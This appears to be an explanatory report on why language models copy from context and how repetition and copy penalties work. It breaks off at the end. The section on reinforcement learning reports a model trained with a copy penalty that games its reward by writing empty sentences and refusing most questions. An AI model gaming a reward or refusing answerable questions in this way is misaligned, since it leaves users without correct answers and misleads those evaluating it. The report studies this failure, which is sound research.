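# What penalties on copied and repeated text do to language models' faithfulness and reasoning

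## What is copying from context, and why do language models do it?

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The text the model processes at each step is its context, which includes the user's prompt, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has already generated. Copying from context means repeating text that is already there.

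Language models constantly copy from their context, mostly to good effect. They need to reuse names, dates and variables from the prompt to be useful. But they also copy too much, as when they summarise an article by stringing together its own sentences, or answer with a pasted paragraph where a number would do. Developers sometimes penalise copying, either during training or while the model generates text. The penalty's effect on the output depends a good deal on what purpose the copying served.

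Researchers usually count copying in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. For example, "within thirty days" is a 3-gram, and "within thirty days of delivery" contains three 3-grams.

### Three kinds of copying

Suppose a user pastes in a lease and asks when the deposit comes back. If the model answers in the lease's own words, "within thirty days of the end of the tenancy", it is copying from the prompt.

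A model can also copy its own earlier output. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gives the example of a small open model that wrote that ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than iridium complexes, then kept repeating the sentence.

Copying from training data is different because the source is not in the context. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, had several models generate text and searched the training data for matches. Runs of more than ten tokens rarely matched. But GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in several cases reproduced entire passages of over 1,000 words from its training set. They suspected the cause was duplicated text in the training data. The Wikipedia text used to train three of the other models contained 159 articles on separate runnings of the Boat Race, a rowing competition,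 and one 100-word run that all three models produced appears 56 times in that text. Unprompted word-for-word reproduction of training data is usually called regurgitation.

The output alone does not always show which kind of copying took place, because a famous sentence may appear in both the prompt and the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted an n-gram as duplicated if it appeared in either the training set or the context, though their results changed little when they counted the training set only. Copying from the prompt and copying from the model's own output are even less distinct, because each token the model writes joins the context, and the same machinery can copy it from there.

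This report covers copying from the prompt, as well as models' repetition of their own output where the same penalties affect it. Regurgitation of training data is a separate problem, discussed only for contrast.

### Why copying pays

Language models copy mostly because of how developers train them. The model predicts each next token in real text and incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave a surname a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, so it strengthens any simple method that raises p for many tokens. Copying is one such method because text repeats itself so much.

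*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), a paper about models with an extra component for copying, reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear earlier in their own 4,000-token context. Documents mention the same people and events repeatedly, speakers in a dialogue repeat each other's words, and code reuses the same variables. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give "the Dursleys" in Harry Potter and "public static void" in Java as examples of repeated phrases.

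It is easy to read too much into the 60%. The figure includes any token that has occurred before, so the second "the" in a document qualifies, as does the second comma, and nobody would call those copied. Şahin and colleagues used a stricter test on a different corpus, the Pile. A token counted only if it and the token just before it had already occurred together, in that order, earlier in the context. Of 41.7 billion training tokens, 31.7% passed. The two corpora differ, so the gap between the figures is not a clean measurement of anything, but the lower one seems closer to the share of text that a copying rule could help to predict. (Even that is generous, since a second "of the" passes too.)

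Copying from context helps lower a model's loss. Tokens late in a context are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more preceding text to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked this advantage in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th during training. Most of the advantage appeared abruptly early in training, in a short window visible as a bump in the loss curve. A particular copying mechanism formed inside the models in the same window.

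### An induction head, step by step

That mechanism is the induction head, a type of attention head. Most current language models are transformers, networks that use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. At each position, an attention head weights the earlier positions and carries information forward from those with high weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

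Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, copies from context. They gave it the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally".

1. At the first "Sally", a helper known as a previous-token head attends one position back. It adds to the model's internal record for "Sally" the information that the token before it was "Aunt".
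2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head looks for positions whose record reads "the token before me was Aunt". "Sally" matches, so it gets a high weight.
3. The induction head carries "Sally" forward to the current position and raises its logit, the raw score a token has before the scores become probabilities.
4. "Sally" is now the most probable next token.

The first step labels the position after the old "Aunt", so the head can find that position directly, without finding "Aunt" and then moving one place to the right.

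Researchers abbreviate the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, where knowledge of English doesn't help. A head counts as an induction head if, on such a sequence, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Applied repeatedly, the rule reproduces whole passages. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", then "on", then the rest of the sentence.

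Real heads are messier than this. In the Aunt Sally case, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combine two cruder heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal from "Sally" in those heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at the same model's heads on ordinary text and found that those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match loosely. At the word "gleam", one head matched the rhyme with "dream", attended to the line break after "dream", and copied it just as a literal induction head would.

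Language models also seem to have a second route, which copies meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name at once and matter for tasks such as translation. With its 32 strongest token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy word for word. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the aside "not without pleasure", but kept most of the sense. After the same operation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form instead of copying it.

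These few examples come from altering the internals of small models, which is not how any developer's penalty works, but they are relevant to what a penalty might do. A model that cannot copy verbatim may still write coherent text that says roughly the same thing in other words. Whether that text is faithful depends on how closely it keeps the original meaning.

### Measuring how much an output copies

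Text is extractive when it reuses its source's wording and abstractive when it rephrases it. Most text is a mixture, and human editors vary in how much they copy as much as models do. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries, found few long word sequences copied from the articles in BuzzFeed's summaries and a great many in those of CNN and the Daily Mail. Researchers therefore need to measure the degree of copying, and three measures are in common use.

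The overlap rate is the share of an output's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) that also occur in the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes it by listing every distinct n-gram in the prompt, sliding an n-token window along the output one token at a time, and dividing the number of matching windows by the total number of windows. The paper calculates this rate for n = 3 and n = 10. The three-token rate measures the overall volume of copying, though it includes some chance matches, while ten-token matches are almost certainly transcription.

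The other two measures come from *Newsroom* and start by cutting the output into fragments. Beginning at the first word, the procedure takes the longest run that also appears in the source, marks it as a fragment, and carries on from the next word. A word that appears nowhere in the source counts as new. A single shared word is enough to make a fragment. Then:

- coverage = the sum of the fragment lengths ÷ the length of the output;
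- density = the sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ the length of the output.

Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to a copied fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment, so it rises when the copied words come in long runs. If seven words of a ten-word summary are copied, coverage is 0.7 however those words are arranged. Density is 2.5 if they form one fragment of three words and one of four, but only 0.7 if they are scattered singly. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same two formulas to answers based on a supplied document, calling them copy coverage and copy density.

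In this example, each word is a token. The source reads, "The trial found that the drug lowered blood pressure in mice but had no effect in patients." A user asks what the drug did for patients, and the model answers, "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients."

The answer has seven words and therefore five 3-grams. All but "pressure in patients" occur in the source, so the overlap rate is 4/5, or 0.8. The fragments are "the drug lowered blood pressure in" (six words) and "patients" (one word). Coverage is (6 + 1)/7 = 1.0. Density is (6² + 1²)/7, or about 5.3.

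Every word of the answer comes from the source, nearly all of them in one unbroken run, and the answer is false.

### Copied is not the same as faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output says only what its source supports. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, because faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is right. It does not depend on shared wording either, as a few more answers to the same question show.

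| Answer | 3-gram overlap | Coverage | Density | Faithful to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 | No, the source reports no effect in patients |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Misleading, since it leaves out the mice |
| "Had no effect in patients." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| "The medicine did nothing for human subjects." | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Yes |

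The second and third answers are both exact five-word quotations, and their scores are identical. The last answer copies only the word "the" and is accurate. *Newsroom* warned that a summary can rearrange an article's words to convey ideas the article does not contain. Density detects this better than coverage does, but not here, where the false answer has the highest density of the four.

A summary can mislead even when it doesn't splice words together. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) sorts the failures of summaries that copy material directly from the source into five types. In incorrect coreference, a copied "he" follows a sentence about someone else and so refers to the wrong man. In incomplete coreference, it is unclear who "he" is. In incorrect discourse, a sentence that began with a linking word or phrase, such as "but" or "as a result", follows a different sentence than it did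 in the source, which implies a connection the article never made. In incomplete discourse, the other half of the connection is missing. The fifth type covers anything else that misleads, such as a biased selection of true statements.

People can disagree about whether that last type is unfaithful. Under a narrow definition, "The drug lowered blood pressure" is faithful because the source supports it, at least for mice. *Extractive is not Faithful* uses a broader definition, which also counts a summary as unfaithful if it follows from the source but misleads readers. The broader definition seems right for anyone who will act on the summary, but it is much harder to check automatically because the checker has to predict what a reader will conclude.

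Copying is not a bad sign in general. The same paper cites earlier research in which the more extractive summaries were also more faithful, as one would expect, because a sentence copied unchanged gives the model fewer chances to make an error. Copying becomes a problem when the model doesn't select what to copy. Long and colleagues describe what they call "blind copying" in a method that steers a small Llama model towards the words of the supplied document. Its answers had a median coverage of 0.989 and a median density of about 50, so the typical word was part of a very long copied passage. On a test where the document deliberately contradicts common knowledge, the method's step-by-step responses gave the document's answer 17.9% of the time. The same model with an ordinary prompt did so 34.2% of the time, with a coverage of about 0.55.

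## How are copying and repetition penalised?

Developers can penalise copying during decoding or training. A decoding penalty changes the scores of certain tokens while the model generates text, without changing the model. A training penalty changes the model so that it gives those tokens lower probabilities.

Developers designed most of these methods to stop models from repeating the same text in a loop. But several of them also penalise words from the prompt, in some cases only because of a software default. Predicting how a penalty will affect a summary or a quotation therefore requires knowing which text it counts.

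### The repetition penalty

At each step a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a logit xᵢ, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, while sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Keskar and colleagues (2019) describe a drawback of each in *CTRL*. Given a question about the capital of Australia, a good model puts most of the probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will occasionally produce the wrong city. Greedy decoding produces Canberra every time, but in longer texts it tends to get stuck repeating phrases.

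Their compromise was to decode greedily, or nearly so, and to divide the logit of every token the model has already generated by a constant θ:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/Iⱼ), where Iᵢ = θ if token i is among the generated tokens, and Iᵢ = 1 otherwise.

This formula assumes a temperature of 1. The full version also divides every logit by the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A θ of 1 means no penalty, and Keskar and colleagues recommended about 1.2. A token that has occurred ten times gets the same penalty as one that has occurred once.

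Taken literally, the formula would encourage repetition when a logit is negative, because dividing −3 by 1.2 raises it to −2.5. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, avoids this by dividing positive logits by θ and multiplying the rest by θ, which turns −3 into −3.6.

The paper and the software also differ in which tokens they penalise, and this difference matters more for copying. *CTRL* penalises only generated tokens, while vLLM penalises any token that appears in the prompt or the generated text. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for a popular library of language models, gives the same default for decoder-only models, which include most current language models. These models process the prompt and the output as one sequence, and the library's penalty covers all of it unless the user sets an option called prompt_ignore_length. Hugging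 Face also repeats the paper's recommended value of 1.2, although the paper recommended it for a penalty that ignored the prompt.

An example in the documentation shows the difference. Given the prompt "I'm not going to" and no penalty, DistilGPT-2, a small older model, continues "be able to do that. I'm going to be able to do that". With θ at 1.1 and the prompt counted, the second sentence becomes "I'll just have to go out and play". If θ stays at 1.1 but the prompt isn't counted, the second sentence starts with "I'm going to" again.

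### A worked example

This example uses the source sentence from the drug trial: "The trial found that the drug lowered blood pressure in mice but had no effect in patients." A user again asks what the drug did for patients, and the model has so far written "The drug had no effect in". We assume that each word is a token and only four tokens can come next, with the invented logits below. The last two columns show the results of applying a repetition penalty of 1.2 to tokens that already appear in the prompt or output.

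| Next token | Where it has already occurred | Logit | Probability | Penalised logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | Prompt | 6.0 | 60% | 5.0 | 40% |
| humans | Nowhere | 5.2 | 27% | 5.2 | 49% |
| mice | Prompt | 4.5 | 13% | 3.75 | 11% |
| drug | Prompt and output | −1.0 | 0.05% | −1.2 | 0.08% |

The penalty changes the greedy choice from "patients" to "humans", even though the model was about to use the source's word for the first time. "Drug", the only candidate already in the model's output, becomes slightly more probable because its competitors lost more than it did. If the penalty counted only the output, as in *CTRL*, only the logit of "drug" would change, and "patients" would stay at 60%.

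The size of the effect also depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no bearing on the model's original predictions. Adding 10 to all four logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the penalty now divides 16 by 1.2 instead of 6, which lowers the logit by 2.7 instead of 1. "Patients" falls to 13% and "humans" rises to 83%. A θ of 1.2 can therefore be mild in one model and severe in another, so a value that works well for one is a poor guide to the other.

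### Frequency and presence penalties

Subtracting from the logit instead of dividing it removes that problem. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers who use its models, gives this formula for two penalties that they can combine:

xⱼ → xⱼ − cⱼ · α_frequency − [cⱼ > 0] · α_presence

Here cⱼ is the number of times the model has already sampled token j, and the bracket equals 1 if cⱼ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty is a single deduction for any token the model has used, and the frequency penalty grows with every use. OpenAI suggests coefficients of 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably lower the quality of the text, and negative values encourage repetition.

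Because cⱼ counts only sampled tokens, text in the prompt doesn't add to either penalty. vLLM follows OpenAI's definition and also describes both penalties as based on the text generated so far. A model can therefore use any word from a contract in the prompt once without penalty, but a frequency penalty then grows with each repetition. At a setting of 0.5, a tenant's name that the model has already written four times loses 2 from its logit, which divides its odds against any unpenalised token by about 7.4. The penalty applies equally to a name the answer needs and a phrase the model is stuck repeating.

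The formula also does not adjust for the length of the text. At a frequency penalty of 0.3, it subtracts 15 from the logit of a comma that has occurred 50 times, which reduces the comma's odds against an unused token by a factor of more than three million. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) blame this accumulation for the penalty's failures on long reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer. They propose penalising n-gram matches within a sliding window instead.

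A simpler remedy is to limit how far back the count reaches. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, the penalties cover the last 64 tokens by default, according to the manual for Debian's *llama-server*. The manual doesn't specify whether those tokens can include the prompt. Even if they can, most of a long document would lie outside the window from the start, and the rest would drop out once the model had written a few sentences. All of these penalties are off until the user turns them on, as they are in vLLM.

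vLLM also has an option that leaves the logits alone and ends generation when the output repeats the same pattern a set number of times. That saves time and money on a model that is already looping, and has no effect on copying from the prompt.

### Blocking n-grams

The penalties so far work on single tokens, and a confident enough model can override them. N-gram blocking does neither: it makes it impossible for the same run of n tokens to occur twice. Before each new token, the software

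1. takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text;
2. finds every earlier place where the same n − 1 tokens occurred;
3. sets the logit of each token that came next in those places to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

An idealised induction head promotes the token that followed the current one last time, whereas a block with n = 2 forbids that token. Given the Aunt Sally prompt, a model under this block could write any name after "Aunt" except "Sally", the correct one.

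According to Hugging Face's documentation, its no-repeat n-gram option also counts the prompt's n-grams in decoder-only models. Hugging Face advises using the option with care, because a 2-gram block would let an article about New York name the city only once. If the prompt already mentions New York, the model can't write the name at all.

A larger n lets the model copy longer runs of text. Under a 3-gram block, an answer about a lease can repeat any two consecutive tokens of the lease but never three, so it can include "within thirty" but not "within thirty days". The limit applies to tokens, and a single name can easily be three tokens long. OpenAI gives the example of "ChatGPT", which its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits into "Chat", "G" and "PT". If those three tokens appear in the prompt, a 3-gram block rules out the name. The same would apply to many surnames,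 case numbers and chemical terms.

Hugging Face's encoder_no_repeat_ngram_size option blocks n-grams that occur in the prompt but doesn't stop the model from repeating its own output. It is the simplest context-overlap penalty in common software (a penalty on output that also occurs in the prompt), and is meant to make chatbots more talkative. In the documentation's example, Alice says that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. Without the option, a small model copies her lines, including the question, as Bob's reply. When 2-grams from the prompt are blocked, Bob replies, "My cats are very cute."

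In casual conversation, a reply that just repeats what was said is a fault, and almost any new sentence could replace it. But when someone asks about a lease, only a few wordings of the answer are correct, and one of them is in the lease.

Another option, encoder_repetition_penalty, has the opposite purpose and raises the scores of tokens that occur in the prompt. Hugging Face describes it as a way to avoid hallucination, meaning invented content, in tasks such as summarisation. But in the documentation's example, the prompt mentions Alice and Bob and then starts a sentence about the name of the third member. Without the option, a small model correctly continues that the name "was not mentioned". With the option set to 1.2, it says twice that the third member's name was Bob, so here too the copied word makes the answer wrong. One toy example on a small model proves little about summaries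 in general.

### The unlikelihood loss

Training penalties work on the model's own probabilities. To the ordinary loss of −log p, unlikelihood training adds a term that rewards the model for giving low probability to tokens on a list of unwanted candidates. Welleck and colleagues introduced the technique to reduce repetition, and Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, extended it to dialogue. The extra term is

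L_UL = − Σₜ Σ_{c ∈ Cₜ} β(c) · log(1 − p(c | x, y₍<t₎))

where x is the input, y₍<t₎ is the reply up to position t, Cₜ is the set of unwanted candidates at that position, and β(c) is a weight, which is 1 in the simplest case. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus α times L_UL, so α sets the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary loss penalises the model for giving the correct token a low probability, whereas this term penalises it for giving an unwanted token a high one. If the unwanted token has probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Training therefore penalises most heavily the tokens that the model was most likely to copy.

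What the loss discourages depends entirely on Cₜ. Li, Roller and colleagues define two sets for copying and repetition:

- In the context-copy set, the token at position t is a candidate if it belongs to an n-gram that already appeared in the input. The input includes the earlier conversation and any supplied facts.
- In the label-repeat set, the token is a candidate if it belongs to an n-gram that already appeared earlier in the same reply. ("Label" is their word for the reply.)

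In both cases the set contains either that one token or nothing. The researchers apply the loss to replies the model generates during training, not to the human replies in the dataset. The model writes a reply to a real conversation, the software marks every token inside a repeated n-gram, and training lowers the probability of the marked tokens. The distinction matters because the human replies also contain copied phrases, and the ordinary part of the loss still rewards the model for predicting them.

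A developer can use either set alone or combine them, and each sharply reduces the kind of repetition it targets. No other standard method separates copying from self-repetition as cleanly in one formula.

The losses for copying, however, penalise every n-gram the model takes from the input, even if it already copies less than a person would. The paper aims to bring models closer to human habits, and its loss for overusing common words includes a weight, β, that penalises a word only if the model uses it more often than people do. The copying losses have no such threshold, so whether the result resembles human writing depends on the developer's choice of α.

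### DITTO

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, started by measuring how loops form. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability a model gave to each token in each repetition. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and the average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Even sentences made of random tokens showed the effect. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which helps explain why greedy decoding, which tends to produce probable sentences, loops so easily.

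Their remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops. The developer picks a sentence from the training corpus and repeats it until it fills the model's maximum input length, 1,536 tokens in their main experiment. For the token in place l of the n-th repetition, the loss is

L = −log(1 − |P(xₙ,ₗ) − λ · P*(xₙ₋₁,ₗ)|)

P(xₙ,ₗ) is the probability the model gives that token, and P*(xₙ₋₁,ₗ) is the probability it gave the same token one repetition earlier. The asterisk marks the earlier value as fixed during training, so the model can't lower the loss by raising the probability of the earlier copy.

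The loss is zero when the new probability is exactly λ times the old one. Xu and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.5, so each repetition should be half as probable as the one before: a token that starts at 0.4 should go to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. If it instead rises to 0.7 in the second copy, as it might without this training, it is 0.5 away from the target and the loss is about 0.7. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, falling below the target also adds to the loss, so training does not push the probability of repetitions straight to zero.

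Half of the training updates use this loss and the other half use the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues point out that names, set phrases and technical terms legitimately recur throughout a document, but n-gram blocking and the earlier token-level form of unlikelihood training penalise all repetition, whether or not the text needs it. DITTO therefore trains the model on both useful repetition, from the ordinary updates, and useless repetition, from the artificial loops, so that it should learn to tell them apart.

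DITTO trains on artificial loops, each of which is one long text with no division between prompt and output. A model trained this way might therefore become less likely to quote a sentence from its prompt. The effect is probably limited, because the loops repeat a sentence back to back, while a quotation usually appears among other sentences, long after its source.

### Repetition dropout

Li, Lan and colleagues looked for the cause of looping in the training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), they sorted the texts in several datasets by how repetitive each text was, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

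That result is a correlation, and repetitive texts may differ from others in further ways. So the researchers also trained models on complete datasets while preventing them from using the repetitions. Their method, repetition dropout, finds every n-gram that occurs more than once in a training text. With a set probability (0.6 in the main experiments), it hides all occurrences of each such n-gram from the model's attention by adding minus infinity to the attention scores for those positions. The model must still predict the words of the text, but it can't use the hidden ones as context. Induction heads then can't find the earlier occurrences to copy from, so copying does less to reduce the training loss. The method is applied only during training.

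The method has no penalty term. It also differs from loss masking, which keeps chosen tokens in the model's input but excludes them from the loss.

On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Li, Lan and colleagues measured the share of 2-grams in the generated text that repeated an earlier 2-gram. Some results:

| Training | Repeated 2-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
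| Hiding random words | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

The comparison with random words shows that hiding text has only a modest effect by itself, and that most of the improvement comes from hiding the repetitions. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, also rose by more than a quarter. A model that has learned to rely less on earlier text is also worse at predicting useful repetitions. The pattern was the same for legal texts and general web pages.

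Developers can get some of the same benefit by training on less repetitive data. Llama 2 had a repetition rate of 48% in the researchers' test. Further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, lowered the rate to 15%. Training it instead on instruction data built from the more repetitive Wikitext-103 raised the rate to 54%.

### The reward for unique n-grams

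In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers who want to discourage loops commonly subtract a term from the score:

reward = task reward − k · (1 − U/N)

The term is k · (1 − U/N), where N is the total number of n-grams in the output, U is the number of different n-grams among them, and k sets the strength. It is zero if no n-gram occurs twice. The output "no effect no effect no effect" has four 3-grams but only two different ones, so the term is k · (1 − 2/4), or half of k. Li, Roller and colleagues and Li, Lan and colleagues both use 1 − U/N to measure repetition in finished text.

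This formula doesn't include the prompt, so it penalises repetition within the answer but not copying from the prompt. Suppose the model answers the question about the drug trial by pasting in the whole source sentence. The answer has 17 words and 15 3-grams, all different, so the penalty is zero, even though the overlap rate with the prompt is 1.0. A model could transcribe an entire report without penalty if the report contained no repeated 3-grams.

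It can still affect copying indirectly. Quoting a clause once isn't penalised, but quoting it again in the same output lowers U/N, as a loop would. If a model restates a problem before solving it and again to check its answer, the second restatement is penalised.

Longer n-grams distinguish unwanted repetition from normal writing better than shorter ones. In the human-written Wikitext passages that Li, Lan and colleagues measured, 3.6% of 2-grams repeated an earlier one, but only 0.3% of 4-grams did. A reward based on 2-grams therefore penalises a fair amount of normal writing, and more of it as outputs grow longer, because a long text has more chances to reuse phrases such as "of the".

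To discourage copying from the prompt, a developer would have to include a different quantity in the reward, such as the overlap rate. Some recent rewards also distinguish copied evidence from copied irrelevant text.

### Which text each method counts

| Method | When it acts | Text it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty, as defined in *CTRL* | Generation | Output |
| Repetition penalty in Hugging Face and vLLM | Generation | Both by default; Hugging Face can exclude the prompt |
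| Frequency and presence penalties (OpenAI, vLLM) | Generation | Output |
| N-gram blocking (Hugging Face, decoder-only models) | Generation | Both |
| Prompt n-gram blocking (Hugging Face) | Generation | Prompt |
| Unlikelihood loss, context-copy set | Training | Prompt |
| Unlikelihood loss, label-repeat set | Training | Output |
| DITTO | Training | Artificially repeated sentences, with no division into prompt and output |
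| Repetition dropout | Training | Repeated n-grams anywhere in a training text, with no division into prompt and output |
| Unique-n-gram reward | Reinforcement learning | Output |

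## When does a penalty make a less accurate answer score higher?

To discourage copying from the prompt during reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract the overlap rate from the reward. The simplest version is

reward = A − β · O

where A is the probability that the grader accepts the answer as correct, O is the overlap rate, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model could either quote its source or paraphrase it. The quotation earns the higher reward only if

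A_quotation − A_paraphrase > β · (O_quotation − O_paraphrase)

The copied answer scores higher than the paraphrase only if its accuracy advantage exceeds β times its extra overlap. Otherwise, training makes the paraphrase more likely, even when the paraphrase is wrong more often.

### A tenancy example

The probabilities in this example are invented. A lease reads, "The tenant must give the landlord sixty days' written notice before leaving." The tenant asks a model how to end the tenancy, and the model might give any of three answers. Each word is a token, overlap is measured in 3-grams, and β is 0.3.

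| Answer | Accuracy | Overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tenant must give the landlord sixty days' written notice before leaving." | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| "You need to give sixty days' written notice before moving out." | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "You need to give sixty days' notice before moving out." | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The quotation scores 0.15 lower than the last answer, which leaves out the word "written". Its accuracy score is 0.15 higher, but the overlap penalty subtracts 0.3. The quotation would score higher overall only if β were below 0.15. A tenant who relies on the last answer might give notice by phone and later find that it didn't count.

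The middle answer scores higher than the other two, so the model can keep the detail despite the penalty by copying the few words that matter and rephrasing the rest. But deleting "written" would break all three of the middle answer's matching 3-grams and reduce the penalty by 0.1. The middle answer therefore scores higher than the version without "written" only if the grader accepts it at least 10 percentage points more often.

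In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined 131,087 sentences from model answers in which people had marked the unsupported claims. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in word-for-word matches of five words or more. Errors occurred in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others, an accuracy advantage of about 0.10 for copying. If copying a sentence raised its overlap from 0 to 1, any β above roughly 0.1 would favour the less reliable sentences on these figures.

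That is an average, and the gap surely varies. It is probably much wider for a contract clause or a drug dose than for a description of a film, so no single β suits every question. One alternative is to penalise copying only where a good answer wouldn't copy. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from a quality score between 0 and 1 when the model returns the source sentence unchanged, but waives the penalty if the human reference is also unchanged. This requires a reference answer for every training example, and because the penalty applies only to exact copies, the model can avoid it by changing one word.

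### What the grader misses

The last answer's accuracy of 0.80 assumes that the grader sometimes rejects it for omitting "written". A grader that only checked the number of days would accept all three answers equally often. The last answer would then score 0.95, the highest of the three, because the omission would not lower its accuracy and the shorter match would still reduce its penalty by 0.1. If the grader always rejected the omission, the last answer would score 0. At a β of 0.3, the quotation would score higher than the last answer only if the grader rejected the last answer more than 35% of the time.

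A grader that checks only whether the lease supports each sentence can also accept an answer that contains almost no information. For example, "Your lease sets a notice period" is true and shares no 3-gram with the clause, but it is useless to the tenant.

Something similar happened when Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model found supported. In one version they subtracted λ times the share of copied words, and set λ to the gap between the support rates of copied and other sentences in each model's own answers. This is the break-even point of the condition above, where copying a sentence should earn no more than writing one. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, λ was only 0.071. These are its results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

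| Training | Copied words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with copy penalty | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Both trained versions included a second penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A sentence is "empty" if the checker would accept it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of correct short answers that appear in the response.

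The copy penalty reduced copying by more than two thirds, but the model then declined most questions and gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before. Its answers still scored higher with the checker, because the share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 92.0%. Pham and colleagues conclude that the model is rewarded for any sentence the checker can't reject, and that penalising one shortcut leads it to use another.

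The size of the effect varied. Exact match fell in all four trained models, but the refusal rate in the two Llama models, averaged over five datasets, rose only from under 5% to 7–8%. Each result with the copy penalty also comes from a single training run. Still, this is the closest real test of the condition, and the results were worse than the arithmetic alone would predict. The paper's remedy scores each sentence separately and gives copied and empty sentences no credit, instead of subtracting for copying. With it, the same Qwen model kept an exact match of 44.9% on ASQA and almost never refused.

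Other designs have the same trade-off, including rewards for new wording in summaries. When Fang and colleagues penalised overlap with irrelevant text but did not reward use of the relevant text, average accuracy was also lower than without the penalty (72.0 compared with 78.5).

### When the grader accepts every answer

So far β has set the exchange rate between accuracy and overlap. A common training method can remove that control. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and each answer receives an advantage:

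advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the answer's reward, std(R) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the grader accepts every answer in a group and there is no penalty, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With an overlap penalty, the rewards become 1 − β · Oᵢ, so any difference between them comes from overlap. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) makes the general point about training AI agents that when outcomes don't vary within a group, the added term must supply the whole learning signal.

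Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β:

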